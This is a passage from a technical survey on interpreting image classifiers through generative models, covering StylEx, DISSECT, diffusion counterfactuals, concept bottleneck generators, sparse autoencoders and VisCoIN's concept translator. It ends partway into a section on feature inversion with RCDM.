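In the second part, other participants described the effect of a coordinate in one to four words. For every StylEx coordinate but one, all the descriptions shared a word, such as "glasses" for the top coordinate of the perceived-age classifier. The same was true of fewer than half of the coordinates from Wu's method.

The study is good evidence that people agree on what a coordinate changes, and the reversal rates show that these changes affect the classifier's decisions. For faces, though, the attributes seem to come from the generator. A StyleGAN2 trained without the age classifier had coordinates that reversed 93.0% of the decisions, and including the classifier in training added less than one percentage point. A good face generator can draw glasses without the classifier, so AttFind only had to locate the coordinate.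 With retinal photographs, a generator trained without the classifier drew only healthy eyes, so it had no coordinate for the disease.

### Glasses and the age classifier, treated both ways

For the age classifier, the StylEx result is that moving one style coordinate sᵢ adds or removes glasses and changes the score. The edit can affect the score only through the classifier's internal activations. If z₁ … z_K are all the activations of a layer through which the whole computation passes, the chain rule gives

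∂C/∂sᵢ = Σₖ (∂C/∂zₖ) · (∂zₖ/∂sᵢ)

AttFind measures the combined effect on the left with finite steps instead of derivatives. One activation that detects glasses may dominate the sum on the right, or the sum may consist of many small contributions from activations that detect other things.

Suppose the classifier has no concept for glasses, but has one for dark outlines around the eyes and one for wrinkles. Its score for "old" is the sum of the two activations. Adding glasses raises the outline activation by 2 and, because the frame covers some skin, lowers the wrinkle activation by 0.5. The score rises by 1.5, and the search returns a single attribute, glasses.

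To study the same attribute from inside the network, a researcher would extract a concept dictionary from a hidden layer, pick the concept most active on people with glasses, multiply its activation by λ and decode the result. In the imagined classifier, that concept would be the outline concept. Raising it might add glasses to one face and heavy make-up to another, which would show that "glasses" is too narrow a name for it. Raising the wrinkle concept would age the skin without adding glasses. The 2024 system of Parekh and colleagues takes this approach, learning concepts in the classifier and then mapping them to the latent space of a fixed generator.

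Conversely, a classifier may have a concept that responds precisely to glasses but does not affect the age score. Changing this concept and decoding the result could show it clearly, but AttFind would rank the glasses coordinate near the bottom because moving it would leave the score almost unchanged.

### From GANs to diffusion counterfactuals

A classifier may respond to several attributes, and a search for them can return the same one more than once. *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) discourages this repetition while training the generator. The generator receives a photograph, a concept number k and a target probability α, and learns to alter the photograph so that the classifier assigns it probability α. Another network, the disentangler, compares the original and altered images and predicts k. Training therefore penalizes the generator if two concept numbers produce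 similar changes.

DISSECT was tested on a deliberately biased smile classifier. In the classifier's training photographs, every smiling person had blond hair or a fringe, and everyone else had dark hair and no fringe. DISSECT learned two concepts, one that mainly turned the hair blond and one that moved the image towards having a fringe. A comparison method without the disentangler produced the same change for both concept numbers. A separate classifier could identify the concept number behind a change with 95.0% accuracy for DISSECT and 18.7% for the comparison method. Yet both methods put nearly all the altered images on the intended side of the smile classifier's decision boundary (99.2% and 99.5%). The number of concepts found therefore depended on how the generator was trained, and the smile classifier's output could not be used to determine which number was right.

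Diffusion models have since become the standard tool for such counterfactuals, according to Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*. The usual procedure adds noise to a photograph up to an intermediate step, then removes it while steering the image towards a target class y. At each step, the classifier's gradient modifies the noise estimate:

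ε̂ = ε(xₜ) − √(1 − αₜ) · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

Removing this modified noise also moves the image towards a higher probability of y. But most classifiers have learned only from clean images, so their gradients on noisy ones are unreliable. DiME (2022) estimates a clean image at every step and applies the classifier to that, which takes about 1,800 steps per counterfactual. DVCE (2022) stabilises the gradient within a single denoising run. Both methods steer the image towards a class as a whole and do not divide the change into concepts.

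Oueslati and colleagues' own method, C-VCE, changes an image one concept at a time. The middle of its diffusion network contains a concept bottleneck, a layer whose entries stand for properties that people have labelled in advance, such as smiling. The user switches an entry from 0 to 1, and denoising continues with the new value. A mask confines the change to regions where a classifier's gradient is large. When adding smiles to photographs of celebrities, C-VCE succeeded for 97.9% of images, compared with 99.8% for a latent-space version of DVCE. However, C-VCE changed the images less, with an average absolute difference of 0.0156 against 0.0227.

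The methods differed far more when the task was to add a beard to a photograph of a woman, a combination that is rare in the training data. The DVCE version succeeded in 74.8% of cases, often with visible artefacts, and C-VCE in 1.3%. Oueslati and colleagues treat the suppressed edits as a strength because the images stay consistent with the data, but this is a serious limitation for investigating a classifier. Testing whether a gender classifier relies on beards regardless of the rest of the face requires pictures of women with beards. If the generator cannot draw them because of its training data, an unchanged prediction gives no information about the classifier.

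### When the generator is the network under study

In other work, researchers study the generator itself. They change a concept inside it, and its remaining layers produce the image. This requires no separate decoder that could misrepresent the concept.

One approach builds named concepts into the generator. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, added a concept bottleneck to VAEs, GANs and diffusion models. For each labelled concept i, the layer computes a vector for its presence, wᵢ⁺, a vector for its absence, wᵢ⁻, and a probability ĉᵢ that it is present. It passes on the mixture

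wᵢ = ĉᵢwᵢ⁺ + (1 − ĉᵢ)wᵢ⁻

and an intervention replaces ĉᵢ with a chosen value. An extra vector carries everything the labels leave out. Training adds two terms to the generator's usual loss: one rewards correct concept probabilities, and the other keeps the extra vector at right angles to the named concepts, so that it doesn't duplicate them. Because the labels determine these concepts, their presence in the generator is a result of its design and not a discovery about what it would have learned unaided.

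Ismail and colleagues found that the bottleneck improved control, but most interventions still failed. They generated images without a concept, switched the concept on, and used a separate classifier to check whether it appeared. With eight concepts on celebrity faces, the concept appeared in 25.6% of images from their GAN and 9.2% from the best conventional GAN. For diffusion models, the rates were 13.8% and 7.2%.

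In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) inserted a small autoencoder into an already trained generator and trained only the autoencoder, using labels from automatic classifiers. On the same kind of test, the method's success rate for a GAN was 47.3%. The rate rose to 61.1% when they used an optimiser to search for a small change to the latent vector that would produce the desired concept. As they point out, this measure does not account for other changes, so adding a smile counts as a success even if the hair also changes colour.

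Sparse autoencoders can find concepts in a generator without labels. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, applied them to SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image diffusion model that needs only one to four denoising steps. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each of four transformer blocks, using the updates that the block makes while the model generates images from 1.5 million captions. The best ones have 5,120 features, with 160 active at each position. To intervene at position (i, j), they change the block's update Δᵢⱼ to

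Δ′ᵢⱼ = Δᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼf

where f is the feature direction and Aᵢⱼ is the amount to add there. Unlike multiplication by λ, this can introduce a feature where it was absent.

To test this systematically, the researchers ran the model twice with the same starting noise and with prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig in one and a bunny in the other. They then moved features from the region of the pig into the run that drew the bunny, and subtracted some of the bunny's features. In eight of nine types of edit, sparse features brought the picture closer to the intended description than individual neurons did, for the same amount of overall change. The exception was deleting an object, where the object sometimes just moved elsewhere in the picture. Edits of colour, material, background and style mostly used features from one late block, and the other edits mostly used features from another.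 But transferring the entire activation difference, without any sparse autoencoder, was also highly effective, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the dictionary divides the model's activations in the right way.

In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) later linked sparse features to named concepts. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a frozen diffusion model, then used CLIP to learn which features move an image towards a description such as "smiling". They scored each edit by dividing the change in the target attribute by the average change in the other attributes, as measured by separate classifiers. For "smiling", the ratio was 4.47, compared with 3.36 for the best of five image-editing methods. For "big nose", it was only 1.06, so the edit changed the other attributes, on average, almost as much as the nose.

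### What each approach can establish about a recognition network

Suppose a sparse feature in SDXL Turbo adds spots to birds. This is direct evidence of how SDXL Turbo draws birds, but it doesn't show that DINOv2 has a feature for spots. A researcher could test whether DINOv2 responds to the change by comparing its activations on the pictures with and without spots, though the concept would still come from the generator.

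A StylEx-style search can show that a visible change affects a recognition network's output, as long as the edit alters nothing else important. A failed search is much weaker evidence, because the result can depend on how many coordinates are changed: ten reversed only 25.0% of the cat-or-dog decisions, but forty reversed 94%. The search also needs an output to measure, and networks such as DINOv2 do not make class decisions. One could use a hidden activation zₖ instead, and the search would then list the generator's attributes that raise or lower it. The list would omit anything that activates zₖ but has no style coordinate.

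Synthesising a neuron's preferred input, as Nguyen and colleagues did, starts from the network's own units and needs no class decision. But the result, like any optimised image, doesn't show what else would activate the neuron. If the image decoder renders altered activations accurately, intervening on a concept found in the network can show what that concept adds to a particular photograph, even if no decision depends on it. Faithfulness, meaning whether the network uses the concept, needs a separate test. For the imagined age classifier, that would mean removing the outline concept and checking whether the predicted age changes.

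## Translating concept activations into the latent space of a pretrained generator

A generator makes images from vectors in its own latent space, and a classifier's concept activations have no fixed relation to those vectors. Displaying the classifier's concepts with a pretrained generator therefore requires converting the activations into latent vectors. Parekh and colleagues (2024) train a concept translator to do this in their system VisCoIN (visualizable concept-based interpretable network). VisCoIN learns a concept dictionary from the hidden layers of a frozen classifier and predicts the class from the concept activations. The translator converts the same activations into latent vectors for a frozen GAN.

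### Viewability

VisCoIN adds viewability to the three requirements of earlier concept networks (fidelity to output, fidelity to input and sparsity). Viewability requires that good images can be reconstructed from the concept activations. A viewer must be able to recognise the input in these images and relate a change in the generated picture to the original photograph. Fidelity to input is a weaker requirement, because a blurred average can satisfy it if the pixel error is low. If a reconstructed bird has no visible eye, the viewer can't see the effect of changing a concept for eye colour.

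Concepts would still need to be viewable even if each had a written label. Some recent concept networks use a language model's descriptions of each class as concepts, and use CLIP to estimate how well each description fits an image. Parekh and colleagues object that there is no reliable way to check whether a concept in these networks responds to what its label describes. Some labels, such as "loyal/honest" for a dog, do not describe anything visible.

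### Two frozen networks and the parts between them

In the main experiments, the classifier f is a ResNet50 convolutional network and the generator G is StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for smaller image datasets. VisCoIN keeps both fixed and trains only a concept extractor, a prediction layer and the translator.

The extractor reads feature maps at three depths of the classifier, converts them to a common 8 × 8 grid, and reduces them to one 3 × 3 map of non-negative numbers per concept. This map is the concept activation zₖ. Parekh and colleagues use 64 concepts for faces and 256 each for birds and cars, so a bird photograph of 196,608 numbers becomes 256 × 9 = 2,304 numbers.

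The prediction layer keeps only the highest of the nine numbers for each concept, mₖ, and computes the score of class c as a weighted sum:

score of class c = m₁V₁c + m₂V₂c + … + m_K V_Kc

Here Vₖc is the learned weight of concept k for class c, and a softmax turns the scores into the probabilities g(x). The basic translator is a single linear layer that maps all the concept activations to a latent vector w. The reconstruction is x̂ = G(w).

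The extractor is itself a trained network, and it computes whatever functions of the classifier's activations help with both prediction and reconstruction. An intervention therefore directly shows a concept of the new predictor g. The original classifier f must contain the information from which the extractor computes this concept, but f may not combine that information in the same way.

Using a pretrained generator avoids having to train a GAN together with the concepts. For faces, Parekh and colleagues used a pretrained generator from NVIDIA. For birds, they fine-tuned an ImageNet generator, which took 21 hours on one GPU, and for cars, they fine-tuned a generator trained on a large collection of car photographs. They gave the generators no class labels, so that class information would have to come through the translator.

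### What each loss term contributes

The training loss is the sum of three groups of terms:

L_output = α · CE(g(x), f(x))

L_rec = ‖x̂ − x‖² + ‖x̂ − x‖₁ + β · LPIPS(x̂, x) + γ · CE(f(x̂), f(x))

L_reg = ‖w − w̄‖² + δ‖z(x)‖₁ + L_orth

CE is the cross-entropy between two predictions, and w̄ is the generator's average latent vector. For birds, the weights are α = 0.5, β = 3, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.2.

L_output trains g to reproduce the classifier's prediction. Because this requires no true labels, half of every training batch can consist of images generated from random latent vectors. When the true labels were the target, accuracy on birds fell from 79.44% to 78.89% and LPIPS rose from 0.545 to 0.559. The weight α balances the two tasks. At 0.1, accuracy was only 76.9%. At 2, it rose slightly to 79.63%, but LPIPS worsened to 0.586.

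In L_rec, the two pixel terms keep colours and shapes in roughly the right places. The LPIPS term contributes most directly to making the reconstructions viewable. The last term, similar to the classifier loss in StylEx, penalises a reconstruction that f classifies differently from the photograph. A larger γ makes the concepts more faithful but the reconstructions less like the originals.

The first term of L_reg keeps the latent vectors near the average, where the generator is most reliable. The second encourages sparse activations. Raising its weight a hundredfold reduced accuracy on birds to 76% and raised LPIPS to 0.629. L_orth pushes the filters for different concepts toward right angles, so that the concepts depend on different combinations of feature maps. Removing L_orth had little effect on the scores, with LPIPS rising to 0.556, but Parekh and colleagues noticed that several concepts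 for the same class were then more likely to capture the same property.

### Viewing the "red eye" concept

Before viewing a concept, the user finds out, without using the generator, which concepts matter for a prediction. The contribution of concept k to the predicted class c is mₖVₖc, and its relevance is this contribution divided by the largest absolute contribution of any concept. Suppose a photograph is classified as a bronzed cowbird, a dark bird with red eyes. If a red-eye concept has mₖ = 2 and Vₖc = 1.5, and a dark-plumage concept has mₖ = 4 and Vₖc = 0.5, their contributions are 3 and 2. If no other concept has a larger absolute contribution, their relevances are 1 and 0.67. A concept's relevance for a class is its average relevance over all images that g assigns to that class.

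The user then chooses a relevant concept and a photograph in which it is active, multiplies all nine numbers of the concept's activation by λ, and generates a new picture. The other concept activations stay the same. The user compares the new picture with the reconstruction at λ = 1.

Raising λ from 1 to 4 for one concept highly relevant to the bronzed cowbird enlarged the bird's red eye. Parekh and colleagues named the concept "red eye" by looking at this change, since VisCoIN does not name concepts. They named other concepts the same way, including "blue upperparts" for another bird, "makeup" for young faces and "radiator grille" for a car model, although some concepts changed two properties at once.

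Subtracting one picture from the other can show where they differ. But it may hide a concept that makes feathers blacker, because the difference is negative and displays as black. Reversing the subtraction or displaying the size of the change at each pixel solves this.

Explaining a species completely can require many such comparisons. For birds, an average of 6.1 concepts per class had a relevance above 0.5, compared with 3.4 for FLINT, and 27.1 had a relevance above 0.2, compared with 10.2. Parekh and colleagues accepted the lower sparsity to get better reconstructions. They also argue that too much compression makes concepts resemble class scores.

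#### How far to raise λ

Parekh and colleagues judged by eye that the changes remained reliable up to a λ of 3 or 4. Larger values can move the latent vector so far from the average that the generator's output becomes less trustworthy. At λ = 4 the pictures were still fairly realistic as a group, with an FID of 11.71 on birds and 9.83 on faces, compared with 26.55 and 21.12 for the optimised images that FLINT uses to display its concepts. VisCoIN's pictures also took much less computation, since each needed one forward pass instead of 1,000 optimisation steps.

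The best step size may still differ from concept to concept. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, edit StyleGAN codes of medical images to locate labelled concepts such as the signs of melanoma. They found that a small step may change too little to see, while a large one may also alter other properties that go with the concept. They therefore generate pictures with steps of different sizes, mark the most changed pixels in each, and keep the pixels marked in at least five pictures. Applying the same procedure to VisCoIN's pictures at different values of λ would help to locate a change, though the viewer would still have to decide what the change means.

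### The translator's columns as directions

With a linear translator, one can calculate exactly how an intervention moves the latent vector. Suppose first that each concept activation is a single number. The translator is a matrix A with one column aₖ for each concept, and it adds its output to the average latent vector:

w = w̄ + z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_K a_K

If all activations are zero, the generator receives w̄ and draws an average bird. Every active concept moves the latent vector away from this average along its own column. Multiplying zₖ by λ changes only one term of the sum, so

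w(λ) = w(1) + (λ − 1) zₖaₖ

If the red-eye activation is 2, setting λ to 0 moves the reconstruction's latent vector by −2aₖ, and setting it to 4 moves it by 6aₖ. The second shift is three times as large, so the visible change should be stronger at λ = 4. If the activation is zero, λ has no effect, so the procedure cannot give a red eye to a bird whose photograph does not already activate the red-eye concept.

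Equal steps along a column may not change the picture equally, because the generator is nonlinear. The same column can also have different visible effects on different birds, since each bird starts from a different latent vector. Parekh and colleagues list the straight path as a limitation, because later research on latent spaces found that straight lines are not always the best way to change one property.

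The pictures depend on the learned columns as much as on the extractor. If two concepts had parallel columns, raising either would produce the same kind of change, even if the extractor computed their activations from different features of the photograph.

VisCoIN's 3 × 3 maps complicate this picture slightly. A linear layer that receives all nine numbers has nine columns for each concept, and the intervention moves the latent vector by

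(λ − 1)(zₖ₁aₖ₁ + zₖ₂aₖ₂ + … + zₖ₉aₖ₉)

For any one photograph, the path is still a straight line, because λ multiplies all nine numbers equally. But a head on the left of the photograph activates different cells from a head on the right, so the red-eye concept may move the two latent vectors in different directions. The translator has to be trained to produce a red eye in both cases. The prediction uses only the highest of the nine numbers, but the picture depends on all of them, so part of a visible change can come from activations that did not affect the class score.

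### Accuracy and reconstruction quality

Parekh and colleagues compared VisCoIN with FLINT and FLAEM on three collections of photographs. The task for CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, was to tell young faces from old ones. CUB-200 contains 200 species of birds, and Stanford Cars contains 196 car models.

| Dataset | System | Accuracy | MSE | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | Original classifier | 87.71% | – | – | – |
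| CelebA-HQ | VisCoIN | 87.71% | 0.094 | 0.405 | 8.55 |
| CelebA-HQ | FLINT | 87.25% | 0.051 | 0.533 | 30.45 |
| CelebA-HQ | FLAEM | 88.18% | 0.119 | 0.688 | 39.73 |
| CUB-200 | Original classifier | 80.56% | – | – | – |
| CUB-200 | VisCoIN | 79.44% | 0.161 | 0.545 | 15.85 |
| CUB-200 | FLINT | 77.2% | 0.113 | 0.712 | 53.16 |
| CUB-200 | FLAEM | 51.76% | 0.217 | 0.75 | 51.15 |
| Stanford Cars | Original classifier | 82.28% | – | – | – |
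| Stanford Cars | VisCoIN | 79.89% | 0.179 | 0.488 | 6.77 |
| Stanford Cars | FLINT | 75.95% | 0.121 | 0.697 | 64.16 |
| Stanford Cars | FLAEM | 50.02% | 0.278 | 0.734 | 69.44 |

Predicting through concepts lowered VisCoIN's accuracy by about one percentage point on birds and two on cars, and did not lower it on faces. Even with equal accuracy, g and f can make different mistakes. The comparison with FLINT is well controlled, because both systems used the same frozen classifier, a similar extractor and the same number of concepts. FLAEM kept most of its default settings, including a different base network and a simple three-layer image decoder, so its low accuracy on birds and cars is weaker evidence about its general design. VisCoIN also had the most consistent edits on all three datasets and the most faithful concepts on birds and cars.

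#### Why FLINT has the lowest pixel error

FLINT had the lowest MSE on every dataset. Its decoder is trained only to minimise squared pixel error, which favours blurred averages. A generator that produces one sharp, plausible image has to fill in details that the activations do not determine, and wrong details increase the error.

The cost of sharp detail can be calculated in an idealised case. Let x be the true image, m the average of all images with the same concept activations, and x′ another image drawn at random from this group. Then

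E‖x − x′‖² = E‖x − m‖² + E‖x′ − m‖² = 2 E‖x − m‖²

A decoder that always produced a perfectly realistic image with the right concept activations would thus have twice the squared error of one that produced the blurred average. VisCoIN's MSE was between 1.4 and 1.8 times FLINT's. The two systems learn different concepts, so the calculation does not predict these ratios, but it shows that a sharper decoder can have a higher MSE without making worse use of the concept activations. VisCoIN also has less freedom to reduce pixel error, because its generator is frozen and its loss includes several other terms.

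The blur that lowers FLINT's MSE raises its LPIPS and FID. Smooth patches produce different activations in a pretrained network than real feathers do, and they change the statistics of the whole collection of images. But VisCoIN has a built-in advantage on both measures. Its training loss includes LPIPS, unlike FLINT's. Its generator had also learned to produce realistic birds before concept training began, so its FID would probably be low even if the translator worked poorly.

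VisCoIN's reconstructions still differ considerably from the photographs. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, so an MSE of 0.161 means a typical pixel difference of about 0.4, or a fifth of the full range. The classifier g identified only 58% of VisCoIN's reconstructed birds correctly, compared with 79.44% of the birds in the photographs. Many reconstructions therefore lose or change details that identify the species. FLINT's reconstructions did far worse, with 4.5% accuracy.

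### The part of the picture that bypasses the concepts

With StyleGAN2, the generated image depends on more than the concept activations. For a 256 × 256 pixel image, the generator uses 14 style vectors, which control successive layers from coarse to fine. Parekh and colleagues found it difficult to predict all of them well from the concept activations, which must also be sparse and useful for classification. They therefore gave the extractor a second output, called the supporting representation. It contains as many numbers as the concept activations, but it has no sparsity penalty and isn't used for classification.

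The supporting representation determines the first three style vectors and the last two, and the concept activations determine the other nine. Parekh and colleagues based this division on earlier research that linked the first four vectors to coarse image features, the next four to intermediate features and the last six to fine ones. They expected most properties that matter for classification to be intermediate or fine, but not at the very finest level.

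On birds, removing the supporting representation raised LPIPS from 0.545 to 0.584. Doubling the dictionary to 512 concepts reversed less than half of this increase, bringing LPIPS to 0.568. Strictly speaking, the standard version of VisCoIN does not meet its own definition of viewability, because its best reconstructions do not come from the concept activations alone. The version without the supporting representation does meet it, and its LPIPS was still much lower than FLINT's 0.712, so the supporting representation accounts for only a minor part of VisCoIN's advantage over FLINT.

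The bypass clearly helps with interventions. Parekh and colleagues keep the supporting representation fixed when they change a concept, so the generator uses the same five style vectors for the pictures before and after the change. Any difference between the two pictures must come from the altered concept activation, and coarse properties such as pose are less likely to change by accident.

The same arrangement can hide part of a concept's meaning. Suppose the extractor had learned a concept for long necks, but the generator controlled neck length mainly through its first three style vectors, which raising the concept's activation could not change. The picture might then show only a weaker effect, such as a change in the plumage that usually goes with a long neck, and the viewer would name the concept after the plumage.

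Removing a concept is also harder to interpret. The extractor computes the supporting representation from the same hidden layers as the concepts, and nothing in the loss prevents the two from carrying the same information. If the supporting representation contained the colour of the eye, some red could remain in the picture at λ = 0, even though the prediction layer no longer received any red-eye activation. The published reconstruction scores don't separate the two contributions, but one could test for this overlap by combining the concept activations of one bird with the supporting representation of another and checking which properties come from which bird.

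### Dictionary size and the need for a translator

To choose the number of concepts, Parekh and colleagues trained VisCoIN on bird images with four dictionary sizes. They also trained a version without a translator, in which the concept activations serve directly as the generator's latent vector.

| Version | Accuracy | MSE | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 concepts | 78.91% | 0.203 | 0.624 | 6.3 |
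| 128 concepts | 79.03% | 0.183 | 0.578 | 8.64 |
| 256 concepts (standard) | 79.44% | 0.161 | 0.545 | 15.85 |
| 512 concepts | 79.78% | 0.156 | 0.537 | 17.27 |
| No translator | 79.24% | 0.182 | 0.572 | 15.96 |

An eightfold increase in the number of concepts raised accuracy by less than one percentage point but reduced LPIPS from 0.624 to 0.537. Sixty-four concepts were almost enough to tell 200 species apart, and most of the others helped the generated image resemble the photograph. Parekh and colleagues chose 256 because doubling the number again improved reconstruction only slightly, and because earlier methods with labelled concepts had used a similar number, 312. The dictionary size is therefore a compromise that suits the image decoder, not an estimate of how many concepts the classifier has learned.

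FID moved in the opposite direction from LPIPS and was best with the smallest dictionary. The system with 64 concepts produced the most realistic collection of birds, but its individual birds resembled their originals least. When Parekh and colleagues removed the supporting representation, FID again improved, from 15.85 to 9.55, while LPIPS got worse. This is probably because a translator with less information about the photograph keeps its latent vectors closer to those for which the generator works best. Parekh and colleagues therefore used LPIPS rather than FID to judge viewability when they chose their settings. For the same reason, the large difference in FID between VisCoIN and FLINT is mostly evidence of the generator's quality.

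Removing the translator moderately worsened reconstruction, raising LPIPS to 0.572. The practical disadvantages may matter more. Without a translator, the number of concepts must equal the number of latent dimensions, and the activations are not sparse, because the frozen generator needs ordinary latent vectors as input. Each concept is also tied to a single latent coordinate, but in many GANs the directions that change one visible property involve several coordinates. A linear translator can learn such directions.

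### Other generators and classifiers

Parekh and colleagues repeated the face experiment with ProgressiveGAN, an older generator that takes a single latent vector. This version needs no supporting representation, so the generated image depends only on the concept activations. Accuracy and MSE hardly changed, at 87.82% and 0.095. FID improved from 8.55 to 6.98, but LPIPS worsened from 0.405 to 0.453. The edits were more consistent, possibly because ProgressiveGAN makes stronger changes to the image. Parekh and colleagues still preferred StyleGAN2, because a change is harder to interpret when the reconstruction looks less like the photograph.

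VisCoIN's design does not depend on a GAN. With a β-VAE with 48 latent dimensions as the generator, it reached an accuracy of 88.06% on the clothing images of FashionMNIST, compared with 86.41% for FLINT. This version was trained without the LPIPS term because the networks used to compute LPIPS were trained on large colour photographs.

VisCoIN can also be used with other classifiers. With ResNet101, a larger convolutional network, accuracy on birds was the same as with ResNet50 and LPIPS was almost the same, at 0.542. With a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, the original classifier's accuracy was 86.66% and VisCoIN's was 85.86%. LPIPS was higher than with ResNet50, at 0.582, and the concepts were less faithful, though one concept still recognisably changed a bird's red front and belly between λ = 0 and λ = 4. The extractor uses only the patch tokens from the transformer's last layer, whereas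 it uses features from three depths of a ResNet. By the last layer, a transformer trained to classify may have discarded details that the generator needs. Parekh and colleagues suggest that using more layers could improve the results.

### Requirements for a generator, and the problem with diffusion models

According to Parekh and colleagues, a suitable generator must have a latent space with far fewer dimensions than the image, because concept activations contain relatively little information. Simple movements in that space must also produce meaningful changes in the image, so that the translator can connect a concept with a direction. Finally, the generator must produce good images of the relevant kind without further guidance. If the generator cannot produce a feature, VisCoIN cannot show a concept that represents it.

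Most GANs and VAEs satisfy the conditions on the latent space, and the good ones also produce suitable images. Latent diffusion models often have a compact latent space and excellent image quality, but their latent space lacks a convenient structure. It is usually that of an autoencoder for compressing images, so each point describes a particular compressed picture. Adding a fixed vector is more likely to disturb that picture locally than to enlarge any bird's eye, wherever it is in the image. Researchers have found meaningful directions inside diffusion models, but Parekh and colleagues considered it too difficult to design a translator that would use them in a straightforward way, though they expected that further research might make this possible.

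No one appears to have published such a translator since. The closest test is by Fang and colleagues, who predict labelled medical concepts from the latent codes of a StyleGAN. On photographs of skin lesions, they replaced these codes with those of a diffusion autoencoder, which reconstructs an image from a learned code and noise. The StyleGAN codes consistently gave better concept predictions. Fang and colleagues had expected this, because whatever the diffusion model recovers from the noise can be missing from the code. The noise would then play much the same role as VisCoIN's supporting representation. But the StyleGAN codes may have done better simply because they are larger. Each contains 14 × 512 = 7,168 numbers, whereas diffusion autoencoders usually have a single code vector of 512. The experiment also does not extend VisCoIN, since the concepts come from the generator's codes and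 there is no separate classifier to explain.

Other researchers have combined concepts with diffusion models without a translator. Oueslati and colleagues build labelled concepts into the diffusion network, and Kulkarni and colleagues add them to an already trained one, so in both cases the concepts are part of the generator. *FeatInv* (2025) and *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) display concepts from a separate vision network by conditioning a diffusion model on that network's representation. An altered representation then guides the denoising directly, so the diffusion model's latent space no longer needs a separate direction for each concept.

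## Diffusion models that turn a network's features back into images

Conditioning a diffusion model on a vision network's activations is a form of feature inversion, the search for images that produce a given representation in a network. Many images can produce the same representation, so the decoder has to select among them.

### Why a representation has many inverses

*Readout Representation* (2025) defines the inverse of a representation h as

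π(h) = the images x that minimise L(f(x), h)

where f is the network and L measures how far apart two representations are, for example by their squared distance. The result is a set because networks discard information. Pooling is the simplest case. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the last feature maps of a ResNet50 contain 7 × 7 × 2,048 numbers, and averaging over the positions leaves 2,048. Any rearrangement of the 49 position vectors has the same average.

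A network can also lose information when its representation is as large as its input. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, point out that one version of CLIP turns 224 × 224 × 3 pixel values into 14 × 14 × 768 numbers, which is 150,528 values in both cases. But CLIP's training does little to make it distinguish two photographs that would have the same caption.

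### One image or several

The oldest inversion methods start from noise and adjust the pixels until the representation matches h. The result depends on the starting noise, the penalty on unnatural images and the path the optimiser takes, as Shu points out in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026).

A trained decoder is faster. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained one to minimize squared pixel error, so its best output is the average of all the images that share a representation. They used it to compare two CLIP-like networks, SigLIP and SigLIP2. SigLIP was trained only to match images with captions, while SigLIP2 was also trained on tasks such as writing captions and predicting masked parts of images. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were better at all four image sizes tested, which suggests that the extra tasks made the network keep more visual detail.

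They also edited the representation, using pairs of photographs that each consisted of an original and a copy with red and blue swapped. From these pairs they estimated a matrix that turns the original's patch vectors into the copy's. Applying the matrix to a new photograph's vectors and decoding the result should swap the two colours. This is a useful test of a decoder because the correct picture is known in advance, which is rarely true for a concept discovered inside a network.

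Because this decoder returns only one image, a viewer cannot tell which of its details the representation determines. A diffusion model can draw many images for the same h. It trains on pairs of photographs and their representations, and an ideal model would draw each image with probability

p(x | h) ∝ p(x) if f(x) = h, and 0 otherwise

where p(x) is the image's probability in the training data. *Controllable Inversion of Black Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion* (2023) concludes that the ordinary noise-prediction loss is enough to sample from this distribution effectively, without a separate term for matching the representation.

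A viewer can then compare several samples to infer what the representation contains. If the bird is always blue but faces left in some samples and right in others, the representation probably records its colour but not its direction. The factor p(x) makes this inference uncertain. Suppose that h does not record the colour of leaves, but 95% of the training photographs that fit h show green ones. Seven independent samples would all have green leaves with probability 0.95⁷, or about 70%, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that h records the colour. Variation can also mislead, because if the decoder hasn't learned to use some part of h, the corresponding detail will vary even though h records it.

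### RCDM and self-supervised networks

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, used this comparison to study networks that learn from unlabelled images. Their representation-conditioned diffusion model, RCDM, takes the pooled vector from a ResNet50 as input. A learned layer reduces this vector from 2,048 numbers to 512, and those 512 numbers adjust the normalisation layers throughout the diffusion model. RCDM uses no class labels, but a separate RCDM must be trained for each representation.

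Many self-supervised methods train a small extra network, the projector, on top of the main network, or backbone. The training loss applies to the projector's output, but users usually discard the projector afterwards and keep the backbone. Images generated from the backbone's vector varied little and kept even the pose and size of an animal. Images generated from the projector's vector varied much more. This fits the finding that, for four networks, simple classifiers trained on the backbone's vector were about 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the projector's.

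The samples also showed that self-supervised backbones keep information they are commonly thought to discard. Self-supervised training often teaches a network to give similar representations to altered versions of a photograph, such as crops or greyscale copies. Yet when Bordes and colleagues made a photograph greyscale or changed the size of the object, the samples from the backbone's vector changed accordingly. The projector's vector seemed to have lost the information about greyscale and background colour. A ResNet50 trained with class labels constrained its samples less than the self-supervised backbones did, and left the background and the style of the object largely undetermined.

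Bordes and colleagues also used RCDM to help explain why a self-supervised network trained with cropping as the only alteration generalised poorly. A classifier on the network's representation reached 95% accuracy on the training images but only about 20% on new ones. For a photograph of a guitar, RCDM's samples had the right colours but no trace of its shape, so the network had apparently learned to recognise images by their colours.

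RCDM also produced an early example of decoding an edited representation. Bordes and colleagues took a photograph of a dog wearing clothes, found the photographs with the most similar representations, and identified the entries that were most often nonzero in those representations. They set these entries to zero in the original photograph's representation and decoded the result. The samples showed clothes without a dog, presumably because most of the similar photographs showed dogs and only one of those dogs wore clothes.

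#### How closely the samples match

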